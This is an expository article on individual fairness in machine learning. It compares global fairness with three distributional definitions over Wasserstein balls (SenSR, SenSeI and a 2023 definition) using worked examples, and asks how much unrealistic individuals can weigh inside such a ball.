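# Individual fairness over a Wasserstein ball, and how it treats unrealistic individuals

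## Individual fairness, similarity and Wasserstein distance

Individual fairness requires a system that makes decisions about people to give similar outputs to people who are similar for the task. Such a system might score loan applications or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most other formal definitions of fairness compare groups, for instance by requiring a bank to approve the same share of women as of men. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed the individual version in *Fairness Through Awareness* because group averages can match while particular people fare badly. In one of their examples, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes no care to invite the strongest of them, who may never get an interview.

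Their condition, for a model whose output is a single number, reads:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

Here f(x) is the output for person x, on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the probability of approving a loan. The distance between two people is d(x, x′), and L is a constant that limits how quickly outputs may change as people become less alike. Dwork and colleagues state the condition for outputs of any kind and omit L, which is equivalent to setting L = 1. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), among others, include the constant in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*.

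Suppose two loan applicants, Ana and Ben, differ in sex and slightly in income, and the distance between them is 0.1. With L = 1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1, so a model that gives Ana 0.80 and Ben 0.65 violates the condition. With L = 2, the limit is 0.2, and the same model satisfies the condition for this pair. A model that gives everybody the same answer satisfies it at any distance. Dwork and colleagues point this out and therefore also aim to choose, from all the models that satisfy the condition, the one that minimizes the decision-maker's loss.

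Researchers who check finished models mostly use a tolerance form, which John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, set out:

if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

The similarity tolerance δ is the largest distance at which two people still count as similar, and ε is the largest allowed difference in their outputs. This notation follows Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*; John and colleagues swap the two letters. With δ = 0.15 and ε = 0.2, Ana and Ben count as similar, and the gap of 0.15 between their outputs is acceptable. A third applicant, Cleo, is at distance 0.16 from Ana, so the two don't count as similar and the rule sets no direct limit on the gap between their outputs.

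The original form loosens gradually with distance, without such a cutoff. It is also stricter at close range, because two applicants at distance zero must get identical outputs, whereas the tolerance form lets their outputs differ by up to ε. Any model that satisfies the original form also satisfies the tolerance form with ε = Lδ, but the converse does not hold.

### The fair metric

Both forms depend on d, a fair metric that measures how similar two people are for the task and ignores differences that should not matter. Two people can be very close under this metric and still differ in obvious ways, which is why Yurochkin and colleagues prefer to call them "comparable". The simplest fair metric adds up weighted differences between features and gives sensitive features such as race or sex a weight of zero, so two applicants who differ only in sex are at distance zero. This is one of several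 metrics used in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022).

Giving a feature zero weight is not enough, because other features can act as proxies for it. A postcode, for example, can carry much of the information in a person's race. Dwork and colleagues list redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, among the abuses that individual fairness should prevent. Many constructions therefore discount correlated features too. Yurochkin and colleagues identify "sensitive directions" in feature space, which are combinations of features that vary with race or sex, and build a metric that ignores movement along them.

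Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They considered justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, knew of no widely accepted fair metric for most tasks. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe obtaining one as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide use.

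Part of the difficulty is moral. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that deciding which differences are relevant already takes a judgement about what fairness requires, so the condition cannot serve as a definition of fairness. That seems right, but individual fairness can still serve as a check once people have agreed on a metric. His second, deeper objection is that some of the values that bear on similarity may have no common measure, in which case no single number can express how alike two people are. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how non-experts choose among fairness measures, some participants raised related worries. Five feared that the way of quantifying similarity could be biased, and one doubted that any standard, objective way to compare people exists.

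Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tried to settle by experiment whether race, sex or age should count towards the similarity of two criminal defendants. They drew 14 pairs of highly similar defendants from Maryland court records and told 234 participants that a model had rated one of each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. One group saw only the criminal histories; three other groups also saw race, sex or age. If participants who were shown a feature had voted "fair" more often than those who saw only the criminal histories, that would have counted against including the feature in the similarity metric.

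The share of "fair" votes was 54.0% with histories alone, 55.9% with race, 58.5% with age and 54.2% with sex, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless recommend counting age and sex and ignoring race, although the votes alone give little support for this. For age, they rely on US law and participants' written comments. The baseline figure is a bigger problem for the whole approach, because more than half of the votes called opposite risk labels fair for pairs that the researchers had selected as highly similar. Many participants evidently did not think those defendants were alike enough to deserve the same label.

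Mukherjee and colleagues propose two ways to learn the whole metric from human judgements. In the first, people supply groups of examples that ought to be comparable, such as the words "he" and "she". The method finds the directions along which members of a group vary and builds a metric that ignores those directions. In the second, people say whether two examples are comparable, and a form of logistic regression fits a metric to their answers. The first method works better when the groups are clean, and the second works better when the judgements are noisy.

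Olson and colleagues ask arbiters an easier question, whether person i is more like person j or person k. They use a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons, which allows for arbiters' mistakes, and prove that the estimated metric approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that a true metric exists and has a particular mathematical form, an assumption Fleisher doubts for many tasks. Learning the metric this way also cannot remove a prejudice that all the arbiters share.

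### Recorded people and possible people

Suppose, all the same, that a metric is in hand. The local violation at a person x is the largest change in output between x and anyone within δ of x:

V(x) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

The local violation runs from 0, for perfectly equal treatment, to 1. If the model gives Ana 0.80, and the outputs for everyone within δ of her lie between 0.65 and 0.84, her local violation is 0.15, the gap between 0.80 and 0.65. The comparison person need not be real. Yurochkin and colleagues model their approach on a kind of audit in which an investigator collects real résumés, swaps the names of white applicants for names more common among African Americans, and looks for a drop in performance. The second candidate in each pair is fictitious.

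The least computationally demanding way to use V(x) is to require V(x) ≤ ε for each of the n people in a data file, but this does not cover new applicants. Benussi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that worked through a finite set of records, since it leaves open the possibility of unfairness everywhere else. They instead propose global individual fairness, which requires V(x) ≤ ε at every point of the input space. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, note that global fairness implies local fairness, but not the reverse.

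"Every point of the input space" includes unrealistic individuals. John and colleagues call an input valid when each feature lies within its own range. Zhang and Sun give the example of weekly working hours from 1 to 100. Such ranges don't restrict how features combine, so if age runs from 17 to 90, a ninety-year-old who works a hundred hours a week is a valid input. Wicker and colleagues state the global condition over all vectors of real numbers, which, taken literally, includes people of negative age.

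Their illustration is a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Global individual fairness requires the model to score the child much like anyone else within δ, such as a three-year-old billionaire of the other sex, though it doesn't require the bank to lend to the child. A model that fails here harms nobody, because neither child will apply. But the global violation is the maximum of V(x), so if V(x) is 0.02 for every plausible applicant and 0.9 for the child, the global violation is 0.9. To pass, a developer must constrain the model in a region that no applicant occupies and search that region for violations too, which is a large part of why global certification takes so much computing time.

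In a remark on their definition, Dwork and colleagues say that it covers real individuals, as opposed to "the potentially huge set of all possible encodings of individuals". The wider requirement, which also covers encodings that match no real person, came with attempts to verify models mechanically, where a box of feature ranges is easier to write down than the set of real people.

Unrealistic individuals also appear in software testing, where several tools generate artificial applicants to detect discrimination by a model. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of such tools, warns that the generated cases are not guaranteed to be realistic and gives the example of a loan to a ten-year-old. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a method that can report the percentage of the input domain on which a network is provably fair. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but the percentage gives a region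 with no real people the same weight as an equally large region with many.

Zhang and Sun also report results from earlier verification work, in which a verifier checked 25 classifiers on three tasks. It proved 19 unfair, could not decide on 6 and passed none. A classifier fails if there is a single offending pair anywhere in the domain, so we cannot tell from these results how many of the 19 would ever mistreat an actual applicant.

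Wicker and colleagues still call global certification "the gold standard", and they have a case. A guarantee at every input needs no assumption about who will apply, so it holds however the population changes. It also doesn't let good treatment of many people offset bad treatment of one, which was much of the reason for moving away from group averages. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should yield finite evidence. A global failure does, because two inputs and their outputs are enough to show it.

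No sample of people can establish this guarantee. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) says that a method that relies on sampling cannot ensure fairness for every pair, and *SenSeI* (2020) adds that violations confined to a region of probability zero are in general impossible to detect. Only a proof based on the model's structure can therefore cover people outside the sample. Some of the violations that the global form forbids could also never appear in any data, because they involve regions where no individuals occur.

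### Moving one population into another

A compromise is to protect every population that resembles the recorded one, which requires a measure of the distance between two populations. The starting point is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n recorded people weight 1/n and stands in for the unknown true population. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) make the same substitution in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* when they test a model for bias.

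The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least cost of turning one into the other. Picture each distribution as heaps of earth on a map of possible people. A plan says how much earth to carry from each place to each other place, so that the first set of heaps becomes the second. Moving mass m over distance D costs m · D^p, where the order p is a number such as 1 or 2. Add up the costs of the cheapest plan, take the p-th root, and the result is the Wasserstein distance of order p:

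W_p(P, Q) = (minimum over all plans of the sum of m · D^p)^(1/p).

As a small example, four loan applicants earn 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars a year. Each has weight ¼, and D is the difference in income in units of ten thousand dollars. We can compare this population with two altered versions. In the first, everybody earns ten thousand more. In the second, only the top earner's income changes, from 50 to 90 thousand.

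| Altered population | Cheapest plan | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60 | four moves of distance 1 | 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1 | √(4 × ¼ × 1²) = 1 |
| 20, 30, 40, 90 | one move of distance 4 | ¼ × 4 = 1 | √(¼ × 4²) = 2 |

Both altered populations are equally far from the original in Wasserstein distance of order 1, but at order 2 the second is twice as far as the first, because squaring makes one long move count for more than several short moves of the same total length.

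The definition takes the least transport cost over all plans, and more than one plan is possible here. Another way to reach 30, 40, 50, 60 is to leave three applicants alone and move the lowest earner from 20 to 60. At order 1, the transport cost of that plan is ¼ × 4 = 1, the same as for four short moves. At order 2, it is ¼ × 4² = 4 before the root, compared with 1 for the short moves, so the short moves determine the distance.

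Yurochkin and colleagues, and later Xue and colleagues, square the fair metric and don't take the square root at the end, so a value of 4 in their papers corresponds to a distance of 2 in the table. D can also be an ordinary distance between feature values rather than the fair metric, as the income gap is here.

The order-1 Wasserstein distance has been used in this field from the outset. Dwork and colleagues call it the Earthmover distance and use it to link individual and group fairness. If D is measured with the fair metric, scaled so that no two people are more than 1 apart, then the Earthmover distance between two groups equals the largest gap in average treatment that an individually fair model (with L = 1) can produce between them. For example, if the distance is 0.3, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 0.3.

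A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a chosen distance, the radius γ, of a central distribution, which here is the empirical distribution. Around the four applicants, a ball of radius 1.5 contains both altered populations at order 1 but only the first at order 2. The radius is meaningful only relative to the units of D. Measuring income in single thousands, for example, would multiply every distance in the table by ten. Wicker and colleagues allow the order p to be any whole number of at least 1.

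Developers work with a whole set of distributions because their model will be used on people who apply after it is finished. Wicker and colleagues study a model whose developers have data only from California but want it to be fair in other states. The developers could guess North Carolina's population and test the model on that guess, but if the guess is wrong, a guarantee for the guessed population may not hold for the real one. A guarantee for every population in the ball holds for the real one, provided the real one lies inside. Distributional individual fairness gives this kind of guarantee by capping the average local violation for every distribution in the ball.

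One alternative to a Wasserstein ball is a set of distributions that differ only in the weights they give the recorded people, but such a set never includes anyone new. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions that give weight to people unlike any in the data, which makes it useful for applicants from another state. A transport plan can also split one person's weight and move a small part of it a long way. Membership in the ball depends only on the total transport cost, so it does not require that a person at the new location could exist.

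## Three definitions of individual fairness over a set of distributions

Researchers have extended individual fairness to sets of distributions in at least three ways. The definitions are easy to confuse because two share the name "distributional individual fairness" and all three contain a small number that limits how far people may move. In the two older definitions, that number sets how similar two people must be before the model must treat them similarly. In the newest, it sets how far a future population may differ from the recorded one.

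In each definition, a hypothetical auditor may alter the recorded data within certain limits, and she looks for the alteration that makes the model look worst. The model passes if her measurement is below a cap even then. The definitions differ in what she may alter and what she measures.

### SenSR: a cap on the loss

Yurochkin and colleagues proposed the oldest of the three, distributionally robust fairness, together with a training method called sensitive subspace robustness, or SenSR. Their auditor has n recorded people, each with a label, such as 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. She edits people's features, and each edit costs the square of the fair-metric distance between the original person and the edited one. She can't edit labels, because that has an infinite cost. Her average spending per person may not exceed a comparison budget b. The definition then reads:

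the maximum of E_P[loss], over all distributions P with W(P, P_n) ≤ b, is at most c.

Here P_n is the empirical distribution, E_P is the average over P, and the loss measures how badly the model's output fits the label. W is the least transport cost under the squared fair metric, without a final square root, and c is the chosen cap.

Yurochkin and colleagues call b a "moving budget" that keeps the auditor from turning people into others who are not comparable to them. Edits that add no distance under the fair metric use none of this budget, so she can change an applicant's sex freely, but changing incomes soon uses it up. If the loss rises sharply under edits within the budget, the model does worse on people comparable to the recorded ones. b therefore does much the same job as the similarity tolerance δ, even though the formula describes a ball of distributions.

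This auditor compares outputs with labels rather than with each other, which ties fairness to accuracy. Suppose 30% of the recorded borrowers repaid, and a bank's model outputs 0 for everybody. The model treats everyone alike, but its average error is 0.3 on every distribution the auditor can reach, so it fails for any cap below 0.3. This is a drawback when the labels reflect past discrimination, because a model then does better by reproducing them. For their theoretical results, Yurochkin and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the ordinary loss on unaltered data from the worst-case loss, which gives the constant model a score of 0.

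### SenSeI: a cap on the change in output

Yurochkin and Sun dropped the labels in *SenSeI*, which is short for "sensitive set invariance", and coined the name distributional individual fairness for the result. Their auditor pairs each recorded person X with a counterpart X′, who can be anyone in the input space, and measures the gap between the two outputs:

R(f) = the maximum of E|f(X) − f(X′)|, over all pairings with E[d(X, X′)] ≤ b.

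A model is fair in this sense if R(f) is at most c. The budget again limits an average fair-metric distance, but the distance is not squared.

The formula generalises the résumé audits that also inspired SenSR. In one audit, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. If we treat the employers as the model, with output 1 for a callback, the economists tested one pairing, in which X′ is the same résumé with a name from the other group. R(f) replaces this one swap with the worst set of swaps that the budget allows, so a name-swap study that fits within the budget gives only a lower bound on R(f).

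The analogy is slightly loose because Yurochkin and Sun equate the difference in callback rates with the share of résumés whose outcome changes, and the two are equal only if every change goes in the same direction. If a white name gains a callback for 7 résumés in 100 and loses one for 2, the rates differ by 5 percentage points, but R(f) counts all 9 changed outcomes.

Because the budget is an average, the auditor can leave 19 of every 20 people unchanged and move the twentieth by 20b. Yurochkin and Sun point out that this makes their definition stricter in one respect than a rule requiring every counterpart to lie within b. In another respect, their definition is weaker than the original condition of Dwork and colleagues, because it caps an average over people rather than the treatment of each person.

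Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a model satisfies the original condition with constant L exactly when, for every distance ρ, moving any possible person by at most ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. SenSeI's requirement covers only one population and one budget.

### The 2023 definition: a cap on the local violation

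Wicker and colleagues use the name distributional individual fairness for a different quantity. They start from the local violation V(x), the largest change in output between x and anyone within δ of x, and require that

the maximum of E_Q[V(X)], over all distributions Q with W_p(Q, P_n) ≤ γ, is at most ε.

The auditor now works in two stages. She first alters the population within the radius γ. Then, for each member of the altered population, she looks for the comparable person whose output differs most. The limit in the second stage, δ, applies to each person separately, so staying closer than δ for one person doesn't let her go beyond δ for another.

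In the résumé experiment, the first stage chooses a city with different applicants, and the second swaps the names on the résumés sent there. The radius γ limits how different the city's applicants may be, and δ determines which swaps leave a résumé comparable. The calculation does not compare the answer a recorded Californian receives with the answer given to the North Carolinian who replaces her in the first stage. It should not, because an applicant with a higher income may well deserve a different answer.

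Wicker and colleagues describe γ as a control on the "relevant portion" of the inputs, and their method measures population shifts with an ordinary norm rather than the fair metric, which fits this reading. They credit the idea of distributional individual fairness to the SenSR paper, and the worst case over a Wasserstein ball does come from there. But SenSR has one limit on distance, while the 2023 definition has two. SenSR also bounds a loss, whereas the 2023 definition bounds a gap between outputs. SenSeI, which Wicker and colleagues cite but don't credit with the idea, is closer to their definition in this second respect.

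The notation adds to the confusion, because the letters ε and δ change places between the papers.

| | SenSR | SenSeI | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped quantity | average loss against the labels | average output gap between recorded people and counterparts | average local violation |
| Limit on how similar people must be | b, on the average squared distance | b, on the average distance | δ, for each person |
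| Limit on how far the population may differ | no separate limit | no shift allowed | γ |
| Symbols in the paper | ε for the budget, δ for the cap | ε for the budget, δ for the cap | γ for the radius, δ for similarity, ε for the cap |

The same construction works for group fairness. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines "Wasserstein distributional fairness" as a cap on the worst group disparity over a Wasserstein ball, on the grounds that population drift makes a measurement on one sample unreliable.

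Taturyan and colleagues object to requiring a guarantee over a whole ball of distributions. They want a guarantee that holds when the share of each demographic group changes, and they calculate how large a ball must be to contain such changes. They measure the ball's radius with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how much weight two distributions give to the same people. If a group makes up 20% of the training data and its share might later lie anywhere from 10% to 90%, the radius must be at least 1.15. They argue that a ball that large also contains distributions that distort the features and labels within each group, so the worst case over the ball is not very informative about a change in group shares alone.

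Their calculation doesn't apply directly to Wasserstein balls, but their concern does, because a radius limits how much a distribution can change but not how it changes. To address this concern, they consider only populations in which the group shares change and everything else stays fixed. This gives tighter guarantees for a narrower set of changes. When they tested this approach on US states held out from training, the rate of positive predictions still varied somewhat with the group's share. They attribute this to states differing in more than their group shares. A developer who moves a model from California to North Carolina faces these other differences too.

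### One feature, three answers

A small example shows how the definitions differ. Each person has a single scaled feature, and the distance between two people is the absolute difference between their values. Everyone in the data has feature value 0 and label 0. The model outputs 0 for values below 1 and 1 for values of 1 or more. Let δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the defaults in Wicker and colleagues' experiments. Let p = 1, and let b = 0.05 for the two older definitions.

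The violation at the data is 0, because everyone within 0.05 of a recorded person also gets output 0. The global violation is 1, because two people on either side of the threshold can be as close as we like and still get opposite outputs.

Under the 2023 definition, the auditor places as many people as possible where V(x) is 1. The nearest such point to 0 is 0.95, since a person there has a neighbour at exactly 1. Moving a share m of the population from 0 to 0.95 uses 0.95m of the radius of 0.1, so m can be at most 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105. The rest stay at 0 and contribute nothing, so the worst average local violation is about 0.105.

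Under SenSeI, the auditor needs counterparts with output 1, and the nearest are at 1. Pairing a share m of the people with counterparts there has a transport cost of m, so the largest share allowed is m = 0.05, and R(f) = 0.05. SenSR gives the same answer with 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. People whom the auditor moves to 1 keep the label 0 but get output 1. The squared cost of the move is 1² = 1, so the auditor can again move 5% of the people.

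SenSR and SenSeI agree here only because of where the threshold is. Two other models show that all three definitions differ. One has its threshold at 2, and the other is a ramp whose output equals x between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Because the ramp can output values between 0 and 1, the SenSR column uses the absolute difference between output and label as the loss, which equals 0–1 loss for the two step models.

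| Model | At the data | SenSR | SenSeI | 2023 definition | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Step at 2 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 1 |
| Ramp from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 2 halves the SenSeI value and divides the SenSR value by four, because SenSR squares the distance. On the ramp, squaring has the opposite effect. It shrinks short distances, so many short moves add little to the total. The SenSR auditor therefore moves everybody by √0.05 ≈ 0.224, which raises the average loss by the same amount.

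SenSeI gives 0.05 for both the step at 1 and the ramp, but the ramp satisfies the condition of Dwork and colleagues with L = 1, while the step violates it for every L. When everyone is at 0, SenSeI's auditor only compares people at 0 with people elsewhere, so she can't tell a gradual rise from a sudden jump. The 2023 definition distinguishes the two because it compares neighbours with each other wherever the auditor has put them.

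For the ramp, doubling b doubles the SenSeI value to 0.1, because people are now compared with counterparts twice as far away. Doubling γ leaves the 2023 value at 0.05, because the ramp treats neighbours as fairly in one population as in another. That value rises to 0.1 only if δ is doubled.

The SenSeI and 2023 quantities are still related. Suppose the auditor moves a recorded person x to y and then finds y's worst neighbour y′. The gap between the outputs for y and y′ is at most the gap between x and y plus the gap between x and y′. If D is the fair metric, the average distance from x to y is at most γ, and the average distance from x to y′ is at most γ + δ. The 2023 violation is therefore at most R(f) with budget γ plus R(f) with budget γ + δ, so a good SenSeI score at a large enough budget gives some protection under the 2023 definition. The bound can be loose. For the step at 1, it is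 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, while the true violation is 0.105. A small 2023 violation does not guarantee a good SenSeI score, because on a ramp stretched over a long distance, neighbours get nearly equal outputs while the outputs at the two ends differ by 1.

Like the original condition, both of these definitions accept a model that gives everyone the same output, because such a model scores exactly 0 for any limits and any data. Yurochkin and Sun note this for SenSeI, and it also applies to the 2023 definition, so developers still have to require accuracy separately.

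### Replacing the budget with a price

None of these maxima looks easy to compute, because the auditor chooses among infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem turns the problem into a much smaller one. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give its general form. For a function ψ, such as the loss, the maximum of E_Q[ψ] over a Wasserstein ball of radius γ equals

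the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λγ^p + the average over recorded people x of max over x′ of [ψ(x′) − λ·D(x, x′)^p].

Instead of a fixed limit on transport cost, the auditor now faces a penalty of λ per unit of that cost, and may move each person wherever the gain in ψ exceeds the penalty. The term λγ^p adds back λ times the original limit. For SenSR, ψ is the loss, the transport cost is the squared fair metric, and b replaces γ^p. In SenSeI's version, the gap |f(x) − f(x′)| replaces ψ(x′).

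For the step at 1 under SenSeI with b = 0.05, suppose the penalty rate is 0.5. Moving each person to 1 then gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the auditor moves everyone, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.525. At a rate of 2, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the auditor moves nobody, and the formula gives 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. At a rate of 1, the gain equals the penalty, and the formula gives 0.05, the exact answer. Any rate gives a valid upper limit on the worst case, and by the theorem, the best rate makes the limit exact. For the 2023 definition, the best rate is 1/0.95, and the same calculation gives 0.105 again.

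The version of the theorem in *SenSeI* assumes that outputs change continuously, so it does not cover a step function. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a version that allows jumps as long as the function takes the higher value at the jump itself. Our model meets this condition because it outputs 1 at exactly 1. Their version also allows two different people to be at distance zero, which many fair metrics require but many earlier duality theorems rule out. In the resulting formula, the auditor first changes each person's sensitive features with no penalty and is then penalized for any further moves.

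What makes SenSR and SenSeI trainable is that the dual form splits into a separate search for each recorded person, linked only by the single number λ. SenSR's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of recorded people.
2. For each of them, search for the edited person with the highest loss minus λ times the squared distance.
3. Raise λ if the edits cost more than b on average, and lower it if they cost less.
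4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the edited people.

SenSeI's algorithm searches for the largest output gap instead. It trains the model on the ordinary loss plus ρ·R(f), where ρ is a weight the developer chooses.

Both algorithms search by following gradients. On the step at 1, this search would fail completely, because the output is flat around 0 and no gradient points towards the threshold. Neural networks are usually smoother than that, but a gradient search can still miss the worst counterpart, so the value it finds may be lower than the true worst case and can't serve as a certificate. For some linear models, no search is needed. Ehyaei and colleagues show that, with linear causal relations between features and certain common losses, the worst-case loss at p = 1 equals the loss under the worst change of sensitive features plus the radius times a penalty on the size of the model's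 weights.

The 2023 definition also has a dual form, with V in place of ψ. Computing V(x) already requires a search over everyone within δ of x, so each step would require one search inside another.

### What the training methods achieved

Yurochkin and colleagues first tested SenSR on a classifier that rates words as positive or negative. A person's name should not affect the rating, but a classifier with ordinary training scored typical white names far above typical African-American ones, by an average of 7.01 on the network's raw output scale. SenSR reduced the average gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. A variant that used the evaluation names to build the fair metric reduced the gap to 0.11.

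They then compared the scores of two sentences, one proposing Italian food and the other Mexican food. The gap was 4.10 with ordinary training, 0.23 with SenSR, and 1.11 with the variant built on the evaluation names. The metric made from a narrow list of examples did best on that list and worse elsewhere, which Yurochkin and colleagues call fairness over-fitting.

Their other test, which the SenSeI paper repeated, used Adult, a standard dataset of about 45,000 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Only a quarter do, so both papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same whether the record lists them as a husband or a wife. Gender and race consistency is the share whose prediction stays the same across changes of sex and race.

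| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Removing sensitive directions from the data | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 |

With ordinary training, about 15% of people would get a different prediction if husband and wife were swapped in their record. SenSR cut this to under 7% but lowered balanced accuracy by four percentage points. Spouse consistency is the more informative of the two measures because the fair metric explicitly ignored sex and race but not the husband and wife entries. The improvement therefore had to carry over to a feature the metric wasn't designed to ignore. Removing the sensitive directions from the data gave perfect consistency for sex and race but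 barely improved spouse consistency. Adversarial debiasing, a method for group fairness, narrowed the gaps between groups but worsened both consistency measures.

The evidence that SenSeI beats SenSR on Adult is weak. SenSeI's spouse consistency was higher by 0.011, but the standard error of SenSR's figure alone was 0.012. SenSeI also did worse on gender consistency, race consistency, and accuracy. Its gender gap in true positive rates was smaller, at 0.043 compared with 0.068 for SenSR.

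Yurochkin and Sun ran two further tests in *SenSeI*. In the first, a classifier flagged toxic comments, and they checked whether its decision stayed the same when they replaced one identity word, such as "gay", with each of 49 others. The decision was stable for 62% of comments with ordinary training, 73% with SenSR and 77% with SenSeI. Balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% with ordinary training to 79.4% with SenSR and 79.1% with SenSeI. Consistency varied by about four percentage points between runs for both methods, so it is again uncertain which of the two is more consistent. In the second test, which predicted occupations from short biographies, SenSeI raised consistency under a gender swap from 94.2% to 97.7% with no loss of accuracy.

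SenSeI's clearer advantage is that developers can trade fairness against accuracy by changing ρ. In a two-dimensional example, Yurochkin and Sun show that SenSR lacks such a setting. Even with a budget of 0, it made the model ignore the sensitive direction completely, and larger budgets changed nothing. In the toxic-comment test, both methods also ran with a budget of 0, so the auditor could make only edits to which the fair metric assigns zero distance. Much of the measured benefit may therefore come from the choice of fair metric rather than the size of the ball.

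None of these consistency scores measures the capped quantities, because each one tests a particular swap, as the résumé study did, and a worse swap could exist. Yurochkin and Sun prove that R(f), computed on n recorded people, approaches its value for the true population as n grows, and they suggest that practitioners can certify a trained model by inspecting it. The proof gives little support for this at realistic sample sizes. If the largest possible distances between inputs and between outputs are both 1, and b = 0.05, one term of their error bound is 960/√n. For Adult's 45,000 people, that term is about 4.5, on a scale that ends at 1, and it falls below 0.1 only beyond 92 million people. The real error is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

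Ehyaei and colleagues later tested their own method on Adult with a measure closer to the 2023 definition. Their "unfair area" is the share of people for whom someone within a chosen distance gets a different yes-or-no prediction. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, this share equals the average local violation when δ is the chosen distance and the radius γ is 0. Over 100 runs, their method had a smaller unfair area than ordinary training and two rival methods at both distances they tried, 0.05 and 0.01. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training.

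## How much an unrealistic individual can count inside the ball

Wicker and colleagues offer distributional individual fairness as a remedy for cases like the three-year-old billionaire. Global fairness restricts how a model may treat the child, and they write that a focus on distributions "removes the constraints on unrealistic individuals". For that to be true, three premises must hold:

1. Global individual fairness caps the local violation at every input, including inputs that match no plausible person.
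2. Distributional individual fairness caps only the average local violation, for each distribution in the Wasserstein ball.
3. No distribution in the ball gives any weight to an unrealistic individual.

If all three hold, the child has no effect on whether a model passes. The first two follow from the definitions. But the average over any distribution that gives the child some weight includes the child's local violation, so the argument works only if the ball contains no such distribution.

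For finite p, the ball contains many populations that include unrealistic individuals. Suppose all the recorded applicants are at 0 on some scale and an unrealistic applicant, such as a child, is at 5. At p = 1, moving 1% of the population from 0 to 5 produces a population at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 from the original, which is inside a ball of radius 0.1. Moving 0.01% of the population to a child at 500 gives the same distance.

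Researchers in optimization count this property as an advantage. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) lists "anticipating black swans" among the reasons for using Wasserstein balls. A black swan is an outcome that differs from everything in the data and could be devastating. Someone planning flood defences wants to allow for a flood larger than any on record, but someone checking a loan model has no such reason to allow for a three-year-old applicant.

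In that literature, weight can move anywhere in the support set, which is the set of outcomes the modeller considers possible. Wicker and colleagues do not restrict this set, so people can move to any vector of real numbers. A developer could make the third premise true by limiting the support set to plausible people, but she would first have to describe who is plausible.

An appendix to Wicker and colleagues' paper contains a theorem that would justify the claim. Under the theorem, everyone in every distribution in the ball lies within some distance rᵢ of a recorded person i, and the sum of the rᵢ^p is at most γ^p. If so, nobody could be further than γ from the data. But the proof shows only that the Wasserstein distance is at most the p-th root of that sum, so a distance below γ doesn't limit the sum. The population with 1% of its members at 5 is a counterexample to the theorem. Its distance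 from the data is 0.05, but one of the rᵢ would have to be at least 5.

### A limit on weight

The ball does limit how much distant people count. Suppose a share m of some distribution in the ball is at least a distance D from everyone in the data. Any plan that produces this distribution must carry that share at least D, which costs at least m · D^p. The total cost can't exceed γ^p, so

m ≤ (γ/D)^p.

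This is a form of Markov's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, use the same reasoning to prove that all the distributions in a ball keep nearly all their weight within one bounded region. For γ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Distance from the data | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
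|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
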